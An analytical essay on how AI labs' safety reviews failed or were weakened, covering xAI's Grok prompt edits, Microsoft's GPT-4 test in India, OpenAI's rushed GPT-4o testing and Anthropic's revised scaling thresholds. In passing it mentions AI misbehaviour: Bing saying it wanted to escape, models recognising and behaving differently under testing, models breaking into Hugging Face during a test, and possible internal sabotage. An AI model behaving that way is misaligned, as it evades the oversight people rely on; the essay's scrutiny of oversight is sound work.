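The July posts are weaker evidence about the promise to enforce review, because xAI did not claim that anyone had skipped it. They do show that review can miss a dangerous instruction. A second engineer who reads "keep it engaging" has little reason to object, since the danger appears only when Grok answers a hateful thread. To find it, xAI would have had to run the new instructions on such threads before release, much as it did afterwards to identify the cause. A rule against one person making changes alone would probably have stopped the May change, but it does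 little to stop a harmful change that two people approve in good faith or that the company wants.

### Who ordered the changes

xAI blamed an individual in February and an unauthorised change in May. Both explanations may be true, but they suit the company, because they make the failure look like one person's misconduct. They also point to a narrow remedy. If the February employee's mistake was not having absorbed the culture, xAI needed only to explain its values better. Yet it left the prompt open enough for someone to evade review less than three months later. Whoever made the May edit, the company was responsible for a system that let the edit through.

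"Unauthorised" could also describe several situations. An employee may have acted alone, or tried to do what they guessed Musk would like. Or a senior person may have asked an engineer to make the change quickly, in which case xAI could still truthfully say that the engineer had circumvented review. Arnold's account of staff who evade rules they don't believe in fits only some of these cases. It doesn't clearly fit the February change either, since the employee reportedly wanted to help and there may have been no rule to disbelieve in.

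People suspected Musk because the February line protected him from criticism, and because he had publicly promoted claims like those Grok repeated in May. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, later told the Washington Post that he would message xAI's engineers asking them to make Grok more "based", slang for being unapologetic about unpopular opinions. St. Clair is in a custody dispute with Musk, and even if her account is accurate, it does not show that he ordered either change.

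Outsiders cannot check who was responsible for the changes without xAI's record of who made and approved each edit, along with any messages that led to it. A published prompt shows the wording of an instruction but not who asked for it. The researcher Renée DiResta wrote in May 2025 that publishing prompts might help or might prove to be "transparency theater" that ended once it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to keep audit trails and to disclose when they had manually adjusted a model because of a news story or an executive's decision. Such disclosures would make it harder for a company to blame a junior employee for something a senior one had requested.

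### Safety staffing at xAI

Former employees say that xAI had very few people to carry out reviews and monitoring. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in early 2026, reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it may have been separate from the monitoring team that xAI promised in May. Two or three people could not have done both jobs, because keeping even one person on watch at all times takes at least four employees working 40 hours a week.

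Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Later that month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that such tools could produce illegal sexual images, but had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok then generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. After the scandal, the company advertised new jobs to expand its safety team.

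Kim's complaint describes a conflict among xAI's leaders. Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's manager, said that "AI safety is useless" and resisted safeguards for Grok 4 in July 2025. According to Kim, Ba also misrepresented a coding model the following month to avoid testing that European law required, until Musk intervened. Kim says that Ba fired him in September, shortly before a planned safety presentation to the leadership, and that most of the safety team left afterwards. These are allegations by a plaintiff seeking damages. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026).

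If Kim is right, the main person bypassing xAI's safety procedures was a manager, and the staff who believed in those procedures objected and then left. That would support the view that pressure comes from above, which rivals Arnold's explanation. Ba, who Fortune (2026) said had led the company's research and safety work, left in February 2026. By then, half of xAI's 12 founders had gone.

Kim says that Musk wanted proper testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. Two other former employees, both speaking anonymously, blame Musk. One told The Verge, in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that "Safety is a dead org at xAI", and that the company had let its safety team go and did little safety review of its models. The other said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety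 concerns*. The sources disagree about who was responsible, but all describe a company in which safety staff had little power.

Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring intended to "improve speed of execution". Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists the four new divisions (the chatbot, coding, video, and software run by AI agents) and quotes Musk telling staff that "What matters is velocity and acceleration." MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, takes its title from Musk's answer to the criticism about safety. Even if engineers in every division take safety seriously, xAI still needs particular people with the time to check a prompt change and the authority to reject it.

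Grok's problems continued after the reorganisation. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 X was urgently investigating new racist posts by the chatbot. Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) reports that SpaceX released Grok 4.7 that September with safety upgrades. Such upgrades can make a model refuse more harmful requests, but they do not determine which employees can change its instructions.

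## Release reviews that gave way to launch dates at Microsoft and OpenAI

xAI blamed individual employees for its unreviewed edits. At Microsoft and OpenAI, the decisions that weakened a safety review came from people with authority over the product. Microsoft reportedly put a new model in front of the public before the review had taken place, and OpenAI set a launch date that left its testers one week.

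### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. The two companies run a Deployment Safety Board, which reviews powerful models. According to Microsoft (2023), the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed that models reaching certain levels of capability would be reviewed "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment".

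In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the Safety Board's approval first. He said the Safety Board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

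Kokotajlo could say this publicly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork, which barred departing staff from criticising the company. He was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in shares, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause. If he had signed, the public might have learned about the test much later.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the Safety Board had approved it. The denial weakened the whistleblowers' case. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft had rejected Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

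In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation that again described a GPT-4 test in India without the Safety Board's clearance. Microsoft has since changed its answer and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing there, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. That settles which model Microsoft used, but the claim that the test lacked clearance still rests on people from OpenAI's side. They include Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, who testified in court in May 2026 that the test came before the Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

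The people using Bing in India were ordinary customers who did not know they were trying an unreleased model, which weakens any argument a company could make that a limited test is not a release. Microsoft's 2023 description of the Safety Board lists GPT-4 among the models that went through review. This is compatible with the whistleblowers' account, since it would be true even if the review came after the test.

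The evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry comes from a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report. According to Business Standard's summary of it, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, and Microsoft went ahead. The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test. Neither report shows that a particular deadline led Microsoft to skip the Safety Board.

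Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended testing on the public in February 2023, saying "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises the remark. Users do try things that testers never think of, but a public test protects people only if the company acts on the results. In the same month as Mehdi's remark, the new Bing told a New York Times columnist that it was called Sydney, loved him and wanted to escape. Microsoft had a warning before the launch, because users in India seem to have met similar behaviour months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). Some of their complaints may concern older software, because Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", but even those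 would have been a warning.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's board was supposed to oversee the company's safety work, and could have objected to the Indian test if it had known. The New Yorker reported that one director, Tasha McCauley, heard of the test informally after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it there. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

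The directors also received wrong information about other reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors the Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", and that this made it basically impossible for them to judge how well those processes worked. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to an independent review of the directors' decision to fire Altman in November 2023.

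Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a third instance in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

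It is less clear whether that model was released without review. Tokenfeed, a minor news site, says Murati checked with OpenAI's general counsel and sent the model through the safety board anyway. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. If both accounts concern the same model, at least one is wrong. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman, so none of them was neutral.

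These accounts describe a different failure from the one in India. An executive who tells colleagues that a review has already happened, or isn't necessary, doesn't have to overrule anyone, and the reviewers may never learn that they had something to review. Murati's account, at least, suggests that asking the lawyers directly is a simple protection.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI did review GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024. The company had promised the White House in summer 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that leaders had set the launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet it. The testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, although employees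 complained.

OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One person complained to the newspaper that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The newspaper's three sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

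OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The spokesperson said the company had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed", and recalled that "after that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" The team had spent the weeks before the tests on dry runs and had lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

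The single week was only part of GPT-4o's testing. OpenAI says in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. About 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). Comparing GPT-4's six months with GPT-4o's one week therefore exaggerates the decline in testing time. But early versions can differ from the one that customers get, and OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into the single week.

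The preparedness team had also agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that, if the testers found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it let the testers reject the new version without cancelling the launch. But it would work only if they found the problem within the week and the earlier version didn't have the same problem.

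### A duty to test without the power to delay

Safety tests are easy to cut short because they come last. Suppose a lab plans to finish training a model on 1 April, test it for four weeks and launch it at the end of the month. If training finishes three weeks late and the launch date stands, the testers have one week, even though nobody decided to reduce the testing.

The shorter test also finds less. If testers have a 10% chance of finding a particular serious fault on each working day, they have an 88% chance of finding it in four weeks and a 41% chance in one. A team that finds nothing reports the same conclusion after either test, so an executive who reads only the conclusion can't see that the one-week result is much weaker evidence.

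If the testers do find the fault on the Thursday before a Monday launch, the engineers have no time to repair it, so the testers have to ask the leadership to cancel an event that customers, journalists and the rest of the company expect. With a fixed date, the lab launches unless somebody can quickly show that the model is dangerous, instead of waiting until it has reason to think the model is safe. The testers still have to run every test and sign the report, but they have lost the power to delay the launch, which was the reason for testing beforehand.

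Reviews can give way to launch dates even when engineers believe in the danger and the tests. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who left that February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. People who believed in the procedures complained and then left, as we would expect if the pressure to circumvent them came from above.

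However, engineers who thought the tests were pointless would have had no reason to call a newspaper, so these accounts can't show how common such doubt was. Arnold also wanted buy-in from everyone with power over a project, which includes executives. A leader who schedules the launch party before the tests presumably expects the model to pass. But training the engineers would not have changed that leader's mind, and even a testing team that believes in its work needs someone to postpone the launch.

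### From months to days

After launching GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, asked OpenAI about the report. A spokesperson called the company's safety practices "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. The spokesperson also pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published that day.

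A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures had been "very siloed". The employee could not work out what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises or which colleagues were responsible for them. This experience may not have been typical, but it shows a weakness in relying on staff to object, because an employee who doesn't know that the company promised a month of testing has no reason to protest when it allows a week.

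OpenAI also used its own definitions to decide which models needed a published safety report. It released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model". A company that classifies a model this way breaks no rule of its own, like the laboratory director who argues for a lower safety category. The classification may have been correct, but outsiders had less information to check it. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a report that called it a frontier model.

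OpenAI defended its shorter testing mainly by pointing to automation. It told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly with automated tests, and so they took less time. The argument has some merit, because the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough a test is. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and repeat them on every new version, so a week of testing in 2025 might cover more than a month of manual work did in 2022.

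Automation helps most when the testers already know what to ask. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor on GPT-4's red team, connected the model to outside sources such as scientific papers and got it to suggest a new nerve agent. A lab can automate that test now that White has thought of it, but someone still has to think of new tests. Experts also need time to judge whether an answer would work in practice.

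Standard tests also become less informative as models improve. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that many leading models were scoring highly on routine tests of hacking ability, so evaluators could no longer learn much from the scores. One testing company wanted to build a harder version using unpublished software flaws, but each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested, and running the same test faster doesn't help if the model behaves differently during it.

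### Testers outside the companies

The testers in the July 2026 report were outside the labs, and some said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they could not make up the lost time by running more tests at once.

Independent testers may also find it hard to resist a launch date. No executive at the lab can fire them, but the lab can decline to invite them next time. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, said that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to the short testing periods and limited access. An outside group that demands another month may get no access at all, and the lab can still launch on schedule.

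Some evaluators think that testing a model just before launch is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Testing earlier would also reduce deadline pressure, because a lab that finds a fault during training hasn't yet promised the model to anyone.

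### The objections of 2026

By late 2026, some researchers doubted that any amount of testing would make the newest models safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside both companies. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

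These people were mostly predicting what executives would do, so their fears are not evidence that either company had skipped a review. OpenAI had also shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, and it said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security and might hold back again "even when it costs us". After Anthropic's stock market debut in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

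Staff also need to feel safe objecting. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who said the company was punishing them for being outspoken. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which side is right. But if colleagues believe the researchers, a tester who wants another week has a new reason not to ask for it.

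Mills also reported a debate about whether to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only selected uses of them. That would ease the pressure of a public launch date, but those models would also skip any review that only a public release triggers, while the company's own staff kept using them. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

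## Anthropic's safety thresholds and disputes over whether they were met

A lab can shorten a safety test to meet a launch date, and it also decides what counts as passing. It writes its own safety framework, runs the tests and interprets the results. It can therefore meet the framework's requirements without serving their purpose, by rewording a threshold or choosing a lenient test, and no employee has to break a rule. Anthropic is the easiest lab to check for this because it publishes each version of its framework with a log of changes. That openness also exposes it to more criticism than companies that publish less, so the number of disputes about a lab is a poor measure of how careful it is.

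### How the policy ties safeguards to capabilities

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, that version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

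One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls its safeguards for such models ASL-3. The deployment safeguards are filters and access controls that keep users from getting dangerous answers, and the security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it thought might miss new risks or raise false alarms. Its staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to avoid the stricter safeguards, but it also made the decision depend more on their judgement.

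A lab can relax its safety requirements by weakening the safeguards or by making it easier to conclude that a model has not reached the threshold, and critics have accused Anthropic of doing both.

### The lapses Anthropic disclosed in 2024

Along with the October 2024 update, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
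- It replaced the tasks that the policy named for measuring a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- It left basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance out of some tests, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, it did not design its tests to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale between the model and the threshold.

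Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques seem the most serious, because testing without them can make a model look less capable than it is, which biases the decision toward release. Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps. It addressed the late tests by extending the testing interval to six months, and it addressed the missing margin by dropping the sixfold figure.

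Anthropic loosened the rule after breaking it, which looks bad. It said the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness, and that nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. If so, the old deadline encouraged Goodharting, and the looser one may have produced better tests.

Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and published the results, but such a review can find only what the company notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's second Risk Report, notes that Anthropic had by then disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had previously missed in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

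### Insiders and the May 2025 security standard

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 when it launched Claude Opus 4. It announced the step on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security half of the standard.

The change was to a footnote about insiders, the employees and others with legitimate access who might steal a model's weights. The old standard covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable people recruited or coerced by a government. The new one excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic could now meet its standard without being able to stop a skilled employee acting alone.

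Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worried about many people using a model without its filters. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the filters, was more likely to cause this than theft was, and that the employees who could steal a model were too few to affect the risk much. For models that automate AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

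The argument about weapons is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic can repair its filters after a jailbreak, but it can't take back stolen weights, so theft could do more harm even if it is less likely. It is also only partly reassuring that few employees are capable of stealing the weights, since one of them could do it alone.

A critic on a forum for AI safety researchers called the justification dubious and thought the timing suggested that Anthropic had not been complying with the old wording. The critic acknowledged that other companies had made weaker security commitments.

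Anthropic had also updated the policy on 31 March without changing the footnote, although its argument for the change would have applied just as well then. Perhaps its staff read the wording closely only when they were about to apply it, and decided that the requirement was wrong. Or perhaps they found that the company could not meet it. The timing fits both explanations, but an assessment of Anthropic's security against the old wording, from before 14 May, could show which is right.

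Anthropic described its use of ASL-3 as a precaution, because it was not sure Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards. That makes it less likely that the narrower standard put anyone in danger, but it doesn't explain why the standard changed that week.

Anthropic announced the insider change in its public log but was less open about another change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company had dropped its promise to define ASL-4, the next level, by the time a model reached ASL-3. This was missing from the main version history but appeared in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

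### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

Automated tests were no longer informative because Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of them. In one test, it sped up code for AI chips 427-fold using an experimental set-up, exceeding the 300-fold mark that Anthropic had set to represent 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic said in the model's safety report, the *System Card* (2026), that it based its decision primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

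In the survey, employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks). Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted those five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

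METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reported that one of the five had never directly answered the survey question, even in the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". METR thought reporting 15 negative answers and one missing answer would be more accurate, and expected Anthropic to correct its account.

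The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16, even though they saw a substantial chance that the model would cross the threshold. Anthropic's policy called for evidence that a model was far from the threshold, but this question could show only that employees thought it would probably fall short. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance".

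The follow-up could also bias the result, because Anthropic rechecked the five answers that pointed towards stricter safeguards, and METR describes no similar check of the other eleven. If the five employees had misunderstood the question, some of the others might have too. METR had no reason to think that the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. Anthropic also told employees that the questionnaire was a main input to the decision, and labelled its key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

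METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their work. The respondents' estimates, which ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain in productivity, support that doubt. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called Anthropic's approach "totally against the spirit of the original RSP".

Even so, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported such an ability. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its published evidence did not establish it, because the survey could have produced the same result for a model that had crossed the threshold.

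Anthropic also had little to gain by concluding that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold. It was already using ASL-3 safeguards, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk that covered much the same subject as the affirmative case. Anthropic also acknowledged that its judgements were "more subjective than we would like". These facts make deliberate Goodharting less likely, but employees who sincerely expect a model to fall short of the threshold can still write a lenient question and recheck only the surprising answers.

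### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it said was based on more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if it would be doing so alone. Anthropic also dropped the lists of controls for future capability levels, which it had found too rigid, and instead calls for developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe.

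Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was that careless rivals would set the pace if it paused alone. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". That makes the change look premature, but it also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company made it before the promise had forced it to stop. An Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity that the company had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not honour, but worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse.

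The new policy still promises to delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research-automation threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough, and expects that it will often lack the information to tell.

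Anthropic weakened its promises about safeguards and, in exchange, promised to publish more. It now issues regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on. One goal was for its own testers to find ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, published by Anthropic, records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, built the testing system, ran the comparison and judged the result. Still, the comparison with outsiders makes success harder to fake than it would be for a goal such as "improve testing".

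### The research threshold after the rewrite

The current policy is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still in force in early December. It has no threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. A separate threshold covers models that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, so the policy still deals with the danger that the old affirmative case addressed. But the threshold for automated research is now much higher. Anthropic meets it in either of two situations:

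- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled if that gain comes in a single year.

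Anthropic clarified this definition twice within five months of the rewrite. In April it specified that capabilities had to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but the overall rate of progress stays constant or falls. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI keeps it at the old rate, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. This does not meet the threshold, because progress is no faster than before.

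Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might just continue. This reason is coherent, but both clarifications made the threshold harder to meet on some reasonable readings, just as AI was taking over more of the company's research. In August 2026, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in a newsletter about AI, that a lab would modify a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crossed it in a seemingly harmless way.

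Anthropic eventually declared that it had met the threshold. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold". According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because although Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

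Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market debut that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on the progress it expected from future models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the definition covers expected as well as observed progress.

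The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic will not always interpret its rules in its own favor. METR's scrutiny may have contributed to the decision, though the company had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Admitting it was also less disruptive for the company than it would once have been. The current policy attaches security projects, closer monitoring of AI development and outside review to the threshold, but no automatic pause.

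### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

OpenAI got into a similar dispute in February 2026 without changing its framework. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman called "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The company said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but was treating it as "High" as a precaution. OpenAI said it had used protections including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

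The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that the framework also required a model at this level to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It pointed to the safety report it had released with the model, where it had explained that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks.

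OpenAI may have intended this reading all along. But fewer models need the extra safeguards under it, and OpenAI published the clarification together with a model that benefited from it. OpenAI was cautious about the model's capability level, where it lacked definitive evidence, but not about the meaning of its own rule. A lab that finds an ambiguity in a safety rule can apply the stricter reading until it has reworded the rule.

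The wording also mattered legally. California's AI safety law prohibits companies from making misleading statements about their compliance, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. Such a law helps outsiders hold a lab to its published commitments, but it also gives labs a reason to make those commitments vague.

The argument resumed in July 2026 over a model OpenAI was using internally. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project and Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the model had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. The Midas Project's founder again relied on "a plain reading" of the text.

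### Telling honest revision from Goodharting

Labs have to revise their policies as they learn more, so a revision does not by itself suggest bad faith. A revision is easier to trust if the lab makes it before knowing which models it will affect. A lab also needs a better justification for making release easier than for making it harder. If the lab publishes its reasons, outsiders can ask whether the same argument would have applied a year earlier.

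The hardest standard for a lab to meet is that an outsider could have predicted its decision from the published policy and the test results. If an outsider could not have, the lab may be choosing its interpretation of the policy after it sees the results.

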